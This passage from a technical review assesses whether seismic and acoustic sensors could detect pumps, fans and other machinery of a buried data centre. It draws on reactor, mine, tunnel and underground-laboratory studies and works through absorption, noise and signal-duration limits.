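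The pumps may still have produced lines that this analysis missed. Ten-second pieces give frequency bins 0.1 Hz wide. A single 10-minute spectrum has bins 60 times narrower, which would raise a steady line by up to 18 dB relative to the broadband noise. A real motor's speed varies, so the gain would be smaller. The reference plant's pump line at 24.7 or 29.6 Hz remains plausible, but these tests do not directly support it.

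Two more pumps, which cool the reactor's pool, ran inside the main building during the same test. None of the seismometers detected them. Chai and colleagues do not give a reason, but these pumps may be smaller than the ones at the tower or sit on a foundation that passes on less vibration. Similarly, at KAGRA, a compressor's noise was no longer clear 35 m further along the tunnel. The Oak Ridge result is one of the more discouraging findings for detecting a buried data centre, since most of the centre's pumps would be indoors too.

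### Locating a pump by its amplitude

A pump's steady vibration has no clear arrival time, so Chai and colleagues located one of the tower's pumps from the vibration's amplitude, much as Liu and Gao had located the Siberian source. They divided the site into squares 1 m across, assumed the pump was in each square in turn, and calculated the amplitude each seismometer should record. The squares where the calculated amplitudes best matched the measured ones formed half a ring, about 15 m in radius and 5 m wide, around the seismometer with the strongest signal. The actual pump was inside this half ring.

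We would expect a ring if a single close sensor dominates the estimate, since that sensor fixes the distance to the source but not the direction. The lack of sensors to the north-west made this worse. A later study, *Locating Operational Events of the Cooling Tower of a Nuclear Reactor* (2023), also used the direction in which the ground moved at each station. The estimated areas again contained the true sources, and simulations suggested that most of the remaining uncertainty came from sparse coverage and measurement error. The team also identified the source of an unknown event by matching its spectrum to those of known events, and the reactor's staff confirmed the source.

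Locating a source this way requires knowing the wave speed and Q of the ground. Where these are unknown, the 2023 study recommends a targeted experiment to measure them. At Oak Ridge, that meant asking operators to run particular machines at particular times. Outside a hidden plant, a team would need its own source of vibration, such as the shaker truck used in Hamburg, but would learn little about the exact path that vibration takes between the underground halls and the surface.

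Amplitude would also be less informative above a deep plant. Without absorption, a body wave loses six sevenths of its amplitude between 15 m and 105 m from a pump. If the pump is 200 m down, a sensor directly overhead is 200 m away and one 200 m to the side is 283 m away, so the farther sensor still records 71% of the amplitude overhead. Local soil can easily change amplitudes by more than this 29% difference. The sensors would have to spread over at least several hundred metres, and the pump's depth would be another unknown.

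### Estimating whether the reactor is on

*The local seismoacoustic wavefield of a research nuclear reactor* (2020) covers 60 days of data from one station and a full operating cycle. The total seismic and acoustic energy closely followed the reactor's power. A tone at 21.4 Hz, with several harmonics, appeared in both the ground and the air once the reactor reached 90% of nominal power. This is the blade-passing frequency of the cooling tower's two-speed fans at full speed, so it indicates cooling demand, which normally rises with the reactor's power.

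*Monitoring Operational States of a Nuclear Reactor Using Seismoacoustic Signatures* (2022) used machine learning to infer the reactor's operating state and power level. The data came from a single station about 50 m away and, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Nuclear Reactor Power Levels Can Be Monitored Using Seismic, Acoustic Data* (2022), covered a year. One model sorted the records into off, on and transition. A second estimated whether the power was 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90%. The team compared several standard algorithms for each model, and the best ones combined many decision trees. Using both seismic and acoustic data worked better than using either alone, and the seismic data contributed more.

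The first model was right 98% of the time for on and off. Accuracy was lower for the transition and the power levels, with a minimum of 66%. That is still far better than the 20% or so expected from guessing among five levels if all were equally common. The short time the reactor spends at partial power is one difficulty. In one start-up in April 2020, it went from 10% to full power in about 70 minutes. At six to eight start-ups a year, the models would have had only about seven to nine hours of examples.

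The team measured accuracy by five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the data, testing on the rest, and repeating until every fifth had been used for testing. This can overstate a model's accuracy if neighbouring minutes from the same reactor cycle appear in both the training and test data. Tibbetts, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *Classification of Nuclear Reactor Operations Using Spatial Importance and Multisensor Networks*, avoided this problem by training on earlier weeks and testing on later ones, with a week's gap between them. They had 40 weeks of data from 12 boxes of sensors around the site, which recorded magnetic field, temperature and pressure as well as vibration.

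Their neural network identified on and off correctly 81% of the time, and 88% after they kept only the most useful boxes. They appear to have chosen those boxes by their scores on the same test periods, so the second figure is probably slightly too high. A simpler statistical model scored 58% with all 12 boxes, barely better than the 55% it would have scored by always answering "off". Keeping only three boxes, two of them near the cooling tower, raised its score to 84%. The lower scores show how much accuracy can drop when a model is tested on months it was not trained on. They do not prove that the 98% was inflated, because these boxes took only 16 samples a second and could not record vibration above 8 Hz.

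Both of the models built by Tibbetts and colleagues relied most on the sensor boxes near the cooling tower. In a separate test with one box beside the tower, variation in the magnetic field was the most informative measurement, ahead of acceleration and air pressure. Tibbetts and colleagues also review earlier work in which the best combination of sensors for estimating power was thermal, electromagnetic and chemical, without seismic or acoustic data. In another study they describe, Rao and colleagues estimated power with an error of about 3.5% by combining infrared, electromagnetic and acoustic sensors with a model of the cooling loop. At close range, vibration is one of several useful signals, but not clearly the best.

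The Oak Ridge team also looked for individual operations. *The Seismoacoustic Detection Of Operational Events Around A Small Nuclear Reactor* describes a detector that compares each new spectrum with a baseline and flags statistically unusual changes. The team checked its list of events from a full reactor cycle against the reactor's records. Chai and colleagues report that a related detector found at least 19 kinds of operation in 11 months of seismic data. That figure does not measure how many operations the detector missed or how many of its alarms were false. An observer without the records could have found many of the same changes but would have had no way to identify the operations behind them.

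Even at one station, the signals change over the years. While the reactor was off, the team noticed vibration from a noisy pump. The vibration disappeared when staff replaced the pump. A model that had learned to associate that vibration with a shutdown would have needed retraining.

### A second reactor in Idaho

Applying the methods at another site is a harder test. From January to May 2021, the Oak Ridge team recorded the Advanced Test Reactor at Idaho National Laboratory, a 105 MW research reactor with a cooling tower of similar design. Six stations stood near the tower in an area about 100 m across. *Analysis of Seismoacoustic Data for the Operational Status of Two Nuclear Reactors* (Chai, Marcillo and Maceira, 2023) compared the results with three months of data from WACO.

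The team used clustering, which groups similar records without labels. The computer averaged the spectra over an hour, reduced each average to about ten numbers that preserved most of its variation, and divided the records into two groups. The team then used the operating logs to check how well the groups matched "on" and "off". At Oak Ridge, the best method was more than 99% accurate with vertical ground motion. At one of the Idaho stations, the same method was right for 96.7% of the "on" records and 98.7% of the "off" records. A majority vote of all six Idaho stations was right for 94.8% of the "on" records and 99.1% of the "off" records.

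The procedure worked at both sites, but the computer formed new groups at each, so these figures don't measure how well a model trained at one reactor would work at the other. When the reactor was on, the ground at WACO shook more. At the Idaho station it shook less below 100 Hz, and more only at 120–180 and 240–420 Hz. A rule learned at Oak Ridge that stronger vibration at 5 to 50 Hz means "on" would have given the wrong answer in Idaho.

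Clustering also failed at one Idaho station, where local noise masked the signal. The method needs data from at least one complete cycle, with the reactor both on and off. If a data centre ran throughout the recording, clustering would still produce two groups, but they might only separate day from night.

### Fan speed from sound

Fans are easier to recognise than the reactor's overall state because the ratio of a fan's motor-tone frequency to its blade-tone frequency is the same at any speed. If a fan has N blades and its motor turns G times for each turn of the fan, this ratio is G/N. At Oak Ridge, the two-speed fans at half speed have a blade tone at 10.8 Hz and a motor tone at 15.0 Hz, a ratio of 1.39. Fan C at 80% speed has the same ratio, with tones at 17.0 and 23.6 Hz.

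Eaton, Cárdenas and colleagues (2022), in *An algorithmic approach to predicting mechanical draft cooling tower fan speeds*, built this into a program that works on infrasound. It searches a spectrogram, a chart of how the spectrum changes with time, for blade tones, their harmonics and motor tones. It then assigns each line to a fan using the fixed ratios and the way fans typically behave over time. The program was tested on a four-hour stretch of data from each of the Oak Ridge and Idaho reactors. At both, it estimated the speeds of several fans running at once, and the estimates agreed well with the actual speeds.

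This approach transfers better than the classifiers because it relies on the mechanics of a fan, which are much the same everywhere. However, the researchers had to work out the gearbox ratio by hand at each tower before the program could run. An outsider could do the same from a clear recording, without the operator's logs. Two tones that both drift while keeping a ratio of 1.39 are also good evidence of a geared fan, though power stations, factories and large buildings have geared fans too.

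Sound also gave the longest range of any test at the reactor. In *An Assessment of Persistent Acoustic Monitoring of a Nuclear Reactor*, Cárdenas, Takazawa and colleagues (2023) placed ordinary smartphones in weatherproof boxes 69, 101 and 914 m from the cooling tower. All three recorded the 21.4 Hz tone and seven harmonics. The farthest phone was on a ridge overlooking the tower, and noise there, probably from wind, hid the fans in the total sound level. To recover the fans' signal, the team kept only a band 0.1 Hz wide around each known tone and added up the signal power in those bands. This sum followed the reactor's power far better than the unfiltered sound did.

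The fundamental varied by up to 1.2% between recordings, or about 0.26 Hz, which is more than the width of the filter. The team therefore measured the frequency again each time by comparing the spectrum at full power with the one when the reactor was off. A listener who did not know when the reactor was off would have to search for the tones and recognise them by the regular spacing of the harmonics.

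The phones recorded the cooling-tower fans, not the reactor itself. In September 2020 the sound dipped at all three phones while the reactor was at full power. According to a log entry two minutes later, a fan had tripped and been reset. After some shutdowns the sound stayed at full strength for about 10 minutes, presumably because the fans were still running. Fans may also slow down or stop on colder days while the heat load stays the same, so any estimate of a data centre's computing load from the sound of its fans would have to allow for the weather.

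### Air filters and unlabelled data in Texas

Underground halls also need ventilation, and the closest match among these studies is a set of air filtration systems at a nuclear facility in Texas. In *Characterization of Seismic Signals from Air Filtration Systems in a Nuclear Facility*, Marcillo, Maceira and colleagues recorded these systems from a few hundred metres away, farther than any seismometer in the Oak Ridge fan and pump tests. Their initial results show spectral lines below 50 Hz and broadband energy between 200 and 400 Hz. The reference plant's ventilation fan shafts turn at 16.5 or 19.8 Hz, within the lower range.

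Several filtration units ran at the site on different schedules. To tell their signals apart, the team examined how the ground moved at each frequency and took bearings from more than one station. It also tested which frequencies rose and fell together, which suggests they come from the same machine. These are early results from known equipment, but they suggest that air-moving machines can be detected through the ground at distances comparable to the depth of a buried hall. But the units stood at the surface, so part of the signal could have travelled as surface waves, which a plant 200 m down would barely excite at these frequencies.

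*Exploring Continuous Seismic Data at an Industry Facility Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2025) analysed 59 days of records, without labels, from two stations at an industrial facility in Texas. One algorithm plotted each piece of the record as a point on a map, with similar pieces close together. Another looked for dense clusters of points without being told how many to expect, and found five groups at one station and seven at the other. The team recognised background noise at both stations, and also vehicle traffic, because it followed the working day. Other groups came from sources the team could not identify.

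Traffic was recognisable because its timing was familiar. A machine that runs day and night has no such schedule, and in data like these it could be part of the background. The Oak Ridge researchers could get around this by asking for a fan to be switched off. An inspector at a declared data centre might be able to make the same request, and Chai presents the reactor work as a tool for this kind of cooperative monitoring. Someone searching for an undeclared plant would have to wait for a breakdown, a maintenance shutdown or a change in load.

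## Recordings of machinery in mines and tunnels

At Oak Ridge, the machines and nearly all the sensors were at ground level. Recordings of machines inside rock are scarcer, and most are of boring, coal cutting and blasting. Mines also have ventilation fans and drainage pumps, which resemble a data centre's machinery much more closely because they stay in one place and run for weeks at a time. But seismologists working in mines usually treat fans and pumps as background noise, and few have measured how far the vibration from them travels.

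### Tunnel-boring machines

A tunnel-boring machine presses a rotating head of steel cutters against the rock. Happer and colleagues considered it probably the strongest source to expect when listening to an underground site, because it runs on megawatts of power and is in firm contact with the rock. They reproduce a recording from 29 March 1995, when a geophone on a wellhead at the Town Brook Tunnel project picked up a machine for about 75 seconds before it shut down. They give the surface motion 50 m above a working machine as several micrometres, at frequencies below 100 Hz. A 3-micrometre movement at 50 Hz would have a velocity of over 900 µm/s, but the scale of the published trace only goes up to 150 µm/s, so most of the motion was probably below 10 Hz.

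A velocity of 100 µm/s is about 30,000 times the geophone's own noise in a 1 Hz band, so a sensor directly above such a machine should easily detect it. The recording is a poor basis for estimating vibration at longer distances, because a 10 Hz wave in hard rock is about 500 m long and a sensor only 50 m away also picks up local squeezing of the rock that fades faster than the waves do. A boring machine delivers its power to the rock. The reference plant's main pumps use about as much power in total, 900 kW, but nearly all of it goes into moving water.

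In 1996, a boring machine was digging tunnels at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government planned to bury nuclear waste. Garbin's *Seismic monitoring of the Yucca Mountain facility* used the machine to test whether seismic sensors could reveal someone tunnelling back into a repository. Three stations recorded it while it dug the southern branch. The detection program divided the average signal strength over a short window by the average over a longer one, a ratio that rises when a new source starts. An array and an instrument that measured motion in three directions each gave a bearing, and the timing of the signal then identified the source as the boring machine. Garbin may have relied on the way such machines typically push forward a metre or two and then stop to reset their grip. The public summary gives no distances or location errors, so it does not establish how far away the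 method works.

A detector of this kind would miss a data centre that was already running. Once a steady source has run for longer than the long window, it raises both averages equally and the ratio returns to about 1. Construction would be easier to detect, especially if the builders used explosives. *Seismoacoustic Monitoring of Underground Explosions at Redmond Salt Mine, Utah* (Downey, Albert and Bowman) describes about 1,000 blasts recorded at distances of 3 to 25 km between October 2017 and July 2019. Unless the builders reused an old mine or worked near an active one, a network already in place during construction might find a site whose pumps it could never detect.

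### Tracking work at a coal face

In a longwall mine, a machine called a shearer cuts coal along a long underground wall. As the wall advances, the roof behind it collapses. For *Isolating and Tracking Noise Sources across an Active Longwall Mine*, Rabade, Wu and colleagues recorded with 17 geophones on the ground above and around one such mine from 30 June to 2 August 2018. The wall was about 250 m long and moved roughly 200 m south during that time.

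Their method compares the records from each pair of geophones in five-minute windows and finds the time shift at which the two records match best. This shift is the difference between the wave's travel times to the two geophones. The team averaged these comparisons over the month for one pair of geophones about 0.9 km apart. They classified windows as mining if their correlation with this average was above 0.4, and the rest as background. The mining pattern shifted as the wall moved south, while the background pattern stayed the same all month, which suggests that the sorting worked.

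Each time shift also limits the source's possible positions to a hyperbola on a map, and the hyperbolas from many pairs of geophones overlap at the source. With a single wave speed of 1 km/s for the whole site, the results matched the known position of the wall, and the team could separate clusters of sources 200 m and five minutes apart. Depth was about three times as uncertain as horizontal position. The best estimate was 150 to 200 m, although the small earthquakes at the mine were at 200 to 250 m.

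Mining caused most of these earthquakes, and a separate catalogue lists about 22,000 of them. If they came at a steady rate, there would be more than two in every five-minute window, so the "mining" signal must include cracking rock as well as machinery. Rabade thinks the shearer dominates this signal, according to *Seismic noise analysis could help monitor potential hazards in active mines* (2022), but the team had not investigated whether the method could locate different types of machine. The study is good evidence that a surface array can distinguish a working mine from an idle one, but much weaker evidence that it can distinguish machines from earthquakes.

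Around the Independence Day holiday, the vibration above 1 Hz almost disappeared. Coal mines normally keep their main fans running when nobody is cutting, to stop gas from building up. If this mine did so, the fans' vibration was either too weak to detect at the surface or part of the steady background. The analysis was a poor test for fans because it covered only 1 to 5 Hz, which is below the shaft rate of many fans.

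The method would also work badly on a single pump. Two records of a steady 25 Hz tone match again each time one is shifted by another 0.04 seconds, so no single time shift stands out. Rabade and colleagues locate sources from the smooth outline of the match, which is flat for a pure tone. Locating a pump would require comparing phases, as Bokelmann and Baisch did in Bavaria. To avoid ambiguity, neighbouring sensors would have to be less than half a wavelength apart, which is about 100 m for a 25 Hz wave in hard rock.

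Inside a mine, machine noise is easy to record. Chambers and Shragge, in *Seismoacoustic Monitoring of a Longwall Face Using Distributed Acoustic Sensing*, attached optical fibre to the hydraulic hoses along a coal face about 650 m deep. They also wound fibre around 14 plastic cylinders to make microphones. Over 80 hours, the system recorded vibrations in the rock and equipment as well as sound in the tunnels. Chambers and Shragge examined 33 earthquakes and expected to find many more if they could filter out the periodic noise of the machinery. Because they fixed the fibre to the machinery, the experiment cannot show how far the noise travels. Olivier (2015), in *Using ambient seismic noise correlations to image and monitor underground mines*, describes the noise inside an active mine as localised, high-frequency, unstable and often made up of single tones, and only the single tones would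 help a distant listener.

Machine noise has also been a problem for mine rescue. In *Part Nine*, a study of how to find trapped miners by their seismic signals, Crowley (1974) warned that strong machine noise could make detection impossible unless a seismometer was placed down a very deep hole near the miner. Crowley recommended burying seismometers in narrow boreholes and using many narrowband filters to cover the likely range of frequencies. The same approach would suit a search for a pump whose speed is unknown.

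### The array above Pleasant Gap

Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) has since worked with much denser arrays. ORNL's *Seismic Monitoring of Underground Vibration* (2025) describes a project to detect unusual vibrations that could mean a breach of an underground repository. The project compares geophones on the surface with DAS fibre underground, and checks both against logs of activity at each site.

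The surface data come from an active limestone mine at Pleasant Gap, Pennsylvania. *STILGAR Seismic Array Data* (Cunningham, Maceira and colleagues, 2025) describes two campaigns there in 2023, each lasting about four weeks, with 80 to 100 stations spaced 100 to 400 m apart. The other data come from fibre in the Sanford Underground Research Facility in South Dakota, formerly the Homestake gold mine. In *Mid-Year Report*, Cunningham, Marcillo and Maceira ran a detector of changes in power spectral density on both data sets and compiled a first catalogue of underground events. ORNL's public summaries do not give the depth of the Pleasant Gap mine or the numbers of logged activities the detector found and missed. Without those numbers, the catalogue is evidence that some underground work is detectable from the surface, but it does not show how reliably.

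Miller, Berg and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Subsurface Mining Activity using Cross-Correlation and Local Surface Arrays*, call detection from the surface "a challenging task". They compared the mine at Pleasant Gap with the one at Redmond, where 15 seismometers had recorded for a month in 2018. At both mines, signals from human activity were often periodic and distinct in frequency. The time of day and the stability of the source's position also helped to characterise them. Ordinary earthquake methods could locate the blasts. For the persistent signals, the team used cross-correlation between stations and estimated directions from the motion at single stations. The single-station directions should be treated with caution, because five instruments in the same array in Bavaria recorded the same tone with different directions of motion.

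Pleasant Gap also has noisy equipment above ground. ORNL's *STILGAR* (2025) reports locating noise sources both on the surface and in the mine. At a data centre with pumps underground and dry coolers above them, the two sets of machines would be similarly hard to tell apart, because they might differ mainly in depth, which the coal-mine array measured poorly.

An array this dense is practical only over a suspected site, because covering 100 km² at a spacing of 200 m would take about 2,500 stations.

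### Fans and pumps at underground laboratories

Recordings of fixed machinery through a known thickness of rock are very rare. The generators in the cavern at Oroville Dam produced a steady spectral line that clearly crossed about 1 km of hard rock, but they are far larger than any pump or fan in the reference plant. For ordinary fans and pumps, the best measurements come from underground physics laboratories, where the sensors were in the same rock as the machines or below them. The most useful test would be to run a pump or chiller of known size in a deep hall while seismometers record on the surface above, but none of these laboratories provides such a test.

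The closest example is from the Homestake mine, where Harms, Acernese and colleagues installed seismometers at four levels between 300 and 4,100 feet (91 and 1,250 m) below the surface (*Characterization of the seismic environment at the Sanford Underground Laboratory, South Dakota*, 2010). The mine's ventilation fans were a few hundred metres from the 300-foot station, apparently at or near the surface. They produced clear spectral lines at that station, with a fundamental usually below 10 Hz and harmonics up to the sixth. The lines shifted in frequency when the fans changed speed to suit the load, and the team could follow a maintenance inspection in the record. At 4,100 feet only the fundamental remained, at less than three times the background amplitude.

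A Rayleigh wave would not have reached 1,250 m, because the decay formula predicts that a 5 Hz wave travelling at 3 km/s has only about two millionths of its surface amplitude at that depth. The signal probably travelled down as body waves, although pressure pulses in the ventilation air could also have carried it through the shafts.

If body waves carried the vibration, the measurement also applies in reverse. For a given force, swapping the point where it is applied with the point where the motion is measured leaves the amount of motion unchanged, provided the directions of force and motion are swapped too. A fan exerting the same force on the rock at 4,100 feet would therefore produce a line of about the same amplitude near the surface. But above 1 Hz the background at 300 feet was about ten times stronger than at 4,100 feet, so the line would be less than a third of the noise amplitude.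 Raising it to three times the noise would take a record at least a hundred times longer than the 128-second pieces the Homestake team used, or about three and a half hours, and the fan would have to hold its speed throughout.

This result is fairly encouraging for detecting a plant only 200 m down, but the reference plant's ventilation fans turn at 16.5 or 19.8 Hz instead of about 5 Hz. The force of the Homestake fans is also unknown, so the result cannot be confidently scaled to another fan.

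Homestake also produced some misleading data. Some high-frequency lines at 4,100 feet disappeared after the team adjusted a filter in the recording system, and others at 300 feet were probably electronic interference. Two stations at 4,100 feet had ten times the noise amplitude of a third in the same tunnel, apparently because of weak air currents; the third was in a small, well-isolated chamber away from the main airflow. A seismometer in a ventilated tunnel can therefore record the effect of moving air on the instrument but little vibration from the fan.

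The evidence from KAGRA is less encouraging. The compressor's noise was no longer clear 35 m away, and Badaracco and colleagues found no significant seismic disturbance from the detector's ventilation or cryogenic equipment. This surprised them because the natural background there is so low that even weak machine vibration should be noticeable. Brief disturbances that did produce seismic waves hardly showed beyond about 500 m. Staff switch off many noisy machines during observations, but the air conditioners and cryocoolers have to keep running. These sensors were on the tunnel floor, where a weak source is much easier to detect than at the surface.

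Flowing water is another possible source. *Construction of KAGRA* (2017) reports that seismic noise near the end of one of the detector's arms was higher close to a drain pipe than far from it. The reference plant moves 2.4 m³ of water per second, and its pipes would presumably vibrate too, but turbulent flow mostly produces broadband noise rather than a spectral line.

Fenyvesi, Molnár and Czellár (2019), in *Investigation of infrasound noise background at Mátra Gravitational and Geophysical Laboratory (MGGL)*, measured infrasound in a laboratory 88 m below the surface, in a disused ore mine in Hungary's Mátra mountains. The miners had stopped work that day, and the team switched machines off one at a time. Turning off a nearby water pump barely changed the noise. When they opened a door to a vertical shaft, the air flowing through it raised the noise in two bands between 0.4 and 2 Hz. When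 they turned off the ventilation, the noise fell sharply across almost the whole range from 0.05 to 10 Hz, so the ventilation was the main continuous source.

The Mátra microphone was in the tunnel air, so the test did not measure what reached the surface through the rock. The pump result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a pump with a shaft rate of 25 Hz would produce little sound below 10 Hz. But the test suggests that tunnel air can carry fan noise well, and a data centre's ventilation tunnels have to open to the outside.

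### What the rock and soil above do to the signal

Seismic waves from the machines beneath a data hall have to go around the hall, which is a void directly above them. At 25 Hz the void has little effect, because the wavelength is 200 m and the wave passes a tunnel 15 m wide almost as if it were solid rock. At 250 Hz the wavelength is only 20 m, and the tunnel reflects and scatters much of the wave. Rabade and colleagues also expect scattering and multiple paths to complicate locating sources at frequencies above those they used.

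Boundaries between rock types scatter waves too. At Homestake, slow vibrations from distant oceans had the same amplitude at every station. But the peak vibration from some excavation blasts was much weaker at one station on the 2,000-foot level than at another about 260 m away. Three rock formations meet around the station with the weaker signal, and their boundaries may have reflected the higher frequencies. However, Harms and colleagues could not rule out a poor bond between the station's old concrete platform and the rock as the cause. Anyone comparing amplitudes at a few stations above a buried plant would face the same uncertainty.

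Fractures also increase absorption. With a Q of 200 and a wave speed of 5,000 m/s, 200 m of rock absorbs about 9% of the amplitude of the main pumps' 148 Hz vane tone. If fractures reduced Q to 30 and the speed to 3,000 m/s, the same thickness would absorb 64%. The 25 Hz shaft-rate tone would lose only 16% in the fractured rock, which is another reason to look for the lower tone.

Twenty metres of soil can absorb as much of a vibration as 200 m of fractured rock. With a Q of 20 and a wave speed of 500 m/s, the soil absorbs 61% of the amplitude at 148 Hz and 15% at 25 Hz. Soil also amplifies some tones, because it is softer than the rock and part of the wave reflects up and down within the layer. For a wave arriving vertically, this layer resonates at 6.25 Hz and its odd multiples, which include 18.75 Hz. If the soil has a density of 1,800 kg/m³, the surface would move about five times as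 much as bare rock at 18.75 Hz, but only about as much as bare rock at 25 Hz. A ventilation fan could therefore produce a stronger line than a pump because its frequency is close to a resonance of the soil, though noise arriving from below at that frequency would be amplified equally.

Uneven ground also makes it harder to locate a source. Happer and colleagues advise using more than the minimum of three sensors and spreading them so that the source lies beneath the array. Otherwise, differences in wave speed can shift the estimated position, especially its depth. At Pleasant Gap, ORNL measured these differences using the arrival times of the mine's blasts. A finished data centre does no blasting, so an outside team would have to use blasts from a nearby quarry or bring its own seismic source, and would need access to the land above the plant.

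## How far a buried data centre's vibration could be detected

Few public estimates exist of how far away a sensor could detect buried machinery. One is in the JASON study, which Happer and colleagues wrote in 1999 for DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. They approximate the ground velocity A at a distance R from a machine as

A ≈ 2.5 µm/s × (100 m / R) × √(εP / 1 W) × exp(−αfR/c)

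Here P is the machine's vibrating power, ε is the fraction of it that enters the ground, f is the frequency, c is the wave speed and α describes absorption. If α is π/Q, the formula is the standard one for a body wave. The study does not estimate ε for pumps or fans, so the formula alone cannot give a detection range.

Happer and colleagues instead based their range on absorption. They assumed a Q of 10 to 30, which they considered typical of the Earth's surface, and were mainly interested in frequencies from 10 to 250 Hz. They concluded that at 250 Hz a sensor must be within 200 to 600 m of the source in rock, or 20 to 60 m in soil. These distances equal Q multiplied by the wavelength, which is 20 m in rock at 250 Hz. Absorption leaves about 4% of the amplitude after Q wavelengths. The same rule gives 2.5 to 7.5 km for a 20 Hz tone in rock, so the short distances apply only to high frequencies.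 The study's summary table nevertheless limits geophones to about 1 km.

The study also considered using lasers on aircraft or satellites to measure vibration. Vents, transformers and exposed pipes might vibrate at around 1 µm/s, which a laser could detect. Bare ground above a buried machine would move much less, and even in the calmest air the laser's noise was 30 dB above a geophone's. Happer and colleagues considered the method impractical for measuring ground vibration beyond a fraction of a kilometre.

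Experience in Korea was another reason for caution. Between 1974 and 1990, a search involving hundreds of people found four North Korean tunnels under the demilitarised zone. The searchers had access to the ground and used seismic listening, but they owed most of their success to defectors, North Korean mistakes and luck. The North Koreans had disguised their blasting with artillery practice.

In a 2004 talk, *Counter Underground Facilities*, Duckworth described DARPA's later programme of passive acoustic, seismic and electromagnetic monitoring. He said DARPA had proved that signals from underground facilities could reveal their function and level of activity. Other signals in the area limited the sensors more than wind or the sensors' own noise did. The prototype used hand-placed sensors, and engineers planned to demonstrate it at two stand-in facilities later that year. Duckworth gave no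 detection ranges and did not say which findings came from vibration and which from the electromagnetic sensors.

### A ventilation fan at 1 km

A range for the reference plant can start from one of its ventilation fans, whose unbalanced rotor pushes on its bearings with 400 N, 20 times a second. Suppose that the whole force reaches the rock, although soft mounts would reduce it. At distances beyond about a wavelength, a force of amplitude F in uniform rock produces a ground velocity of

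v = ωF / (4πρc²R)

where ω is 2π times the frequency and ρ is the density of the rock. The formula gives the velocity in the direction where the wave is strongest. Because c is squared, S waves are stronger than the faster P waves. With a density of 2,700 kg/m³ and an S-wave speed of 3,000 m/s, the velocity at 1 km is 0.00016 µm/s, or 0.16 nm/s, before absorption. The rock moves by only about a hundredth of the width of an atom.

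The two kinds of wave together carry about one microwatt. JASON's formula converts that power into a ground velocity of 0.25 nm/s at 1 km, so the two methods roughly agree. Guessing ε could lead to a large error. If the fan moves 41 m³ of air per second against a pressure of 1 kPa, it does 41 kW of work on the air, and the rock receives about one part in 40 billion of that. Someone who assumed 1% would overestimate the ground velocity by a factor of 20,000.

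### Background noise and the detection threshold

Happer and colleagues put the background noise between 10 and 100 Hz at 0.1 to 10 nm/s in a 1 Hz band. The fan's tone at 1 km is therefore 1.6 times the noise at the quietest sites and a sixtieth of it at the noisiest.

Other measurements support this spread. Bungum (1983) reports noise at the NORSAR array in Norway that converts to 0.2 nm/s at 10 Hz. Above 15 to 20 Hz, local human activity often kept the noise from falling further. Badaracco and colleagues found about 100 times less noise at 10 Hz in KAGRA's tunnels than at Virgo, which is on the surface. *Characterisation of the Bedretto Underground Site for Fundamental Physics Experiments* (2025) reports that noise between 1 and 100 Hz in Switzerland's Bedretto tunnel was at least ten times lower than at candidate physics sites at CERN and Fermilab.

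The calculations below assume ground noise of 0.1 nm/s at a quiet site and 10 nm/s at a noisy one, at both 20 and 120 Hz. The 120 Hz values are less certain, because Wolin and McNamara could not establish the true lower limit of the noise even up to 100 Hz. Ground noise is higher at 2 Hz, where 1 nm/s for a quiet site and 100 nm/s for a noisy one are reasonable values. All these figures assume that the instrument is quieter than the ground. The geophone in the JASON study produces 3.2 nm/s of noise itself, about 30 times the 0.1 nm/s assumed for a quiet site.

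A tone also has to be strong enough to distinguish from a random peak in the noise. In a single frequency bin, random noise exceeds x times its average power with probability e⁻ˣ. A tone with five times the noise amplitude has 12.5 times the noise power, because the mean square of a sine wave is half its squared amplitude. Noise alone reaches that level in about one bin in 270,000, so a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 is a reasonable threshold for a search over thousands of bins.

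*Seismic and acoustic signal identification algorithms*, by Ladd, Alam and colleagues, describes a program that uses a different threshold to detect machines that switch on and off. The program, developed at Sandia National Laboratories in the US, compares the power at each frequency with its recent average. Each test can have a 5% chance of a false alarm because the program reports a change only if six of eight successive tests agree. In ideal random noise, this gives one false alarm per frequency every 60 days, or about eight a day in total if the program monitored all of its roughly 500 frequencies independently.

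In their field test, detection got worse with distance. A machine that produced a 75.2 Hz tone switched on and off ten times in half an hour. At 200 m the tone was nearly 50 dB above the noise, and the detector found every start and stop it had enough data to test, with one false alarm. At a much more distant geophone the tone was less than 15 dB above the noise, and the detector found seven of nine starts but only four of ten stops. Because the detector looks for starts and stops, it would miss a data centre whose machines run continuously. An analyst would instead have to compare the data centre's tones with the noise at neighbouring frequencies.

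### How absorption limits the range

Absorption reduces a wave to 37% of its amplitude over a distance of vQ/(πf), called the decay length. The table compares decay lengths for two values of vQ. Liu and Gao fitted the first to the Siberian tone, and the second is the highest Q in the JASON study multiplied by that study's wave speed for rock.

| Rock | 2.08 Hz | 20 Hz | 120 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
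| High Q (Siberian fit, vQ = 1,700 km/s) | 260 km | 27 km | 4.5 km |
| Low Q (JASON, vQ = 150 km/s) | 23 km | 2.4 km | 0.4 km |

A transformer's hum cannot travel nearly as far as the Siberian tone, however quiet the site, because rock absorbs high frequencies more strongly. Over 30 km of high-Q rock, absorption leaves 90% of the amplitude at 2 Hz but only 0.1% at 120 Hz.

For a plant 200 m down, the true vQ over a path of several kilometres is probably between the Siberian value and JASON's. The Siberian tone crossed hundreds of kilometres of crust, most of it deeper and less fractured than the rock around the plant, whereas JASON's Q describes material near the surface.

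Using the Siberian value at 20 or 120 Hz also assumes that Q is the same at all frequencies, which may overstate the absorption. In *Active vibromonitoring*, Kovalevsky, Glinsky and colleagues describe a 100-ton vibrator whose single-frequency signals can be detected up to 1,400 km away. Such machines usually work at several hertz. At 5 Hz, the Siberian vQ would leave about two millionths of the amplitude after 1,400 km, so the rock along that path probably absorbs less than the fit implies.

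### How long each tone stays steady

The signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the record's length only while the tone stays in one frequency bin. If the speed of a cooling-tower fan wanders by 0.1%, its 2 Hz tone spreads over 0.002 Hz and stays in one bin for about 500 seconds. Even the 2.08 Hz lines from large machines on European and Asian grids wandered by up to 0.003 Hz in the earlier studies that Liu and Gao review, enough to limit the time in one bin to about 330 seconds. A 20 Hz tone from a ventilation fan that wanders by 0.1% stays in one bin for 50 seconds.

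Beyond these times, the ratio improves only with the fourth root of the record's length. Even that improvement requires the tone to stay in the same narrow range all day, which it would not do if it came from a variable-speed fan whose speed changes with the weather.

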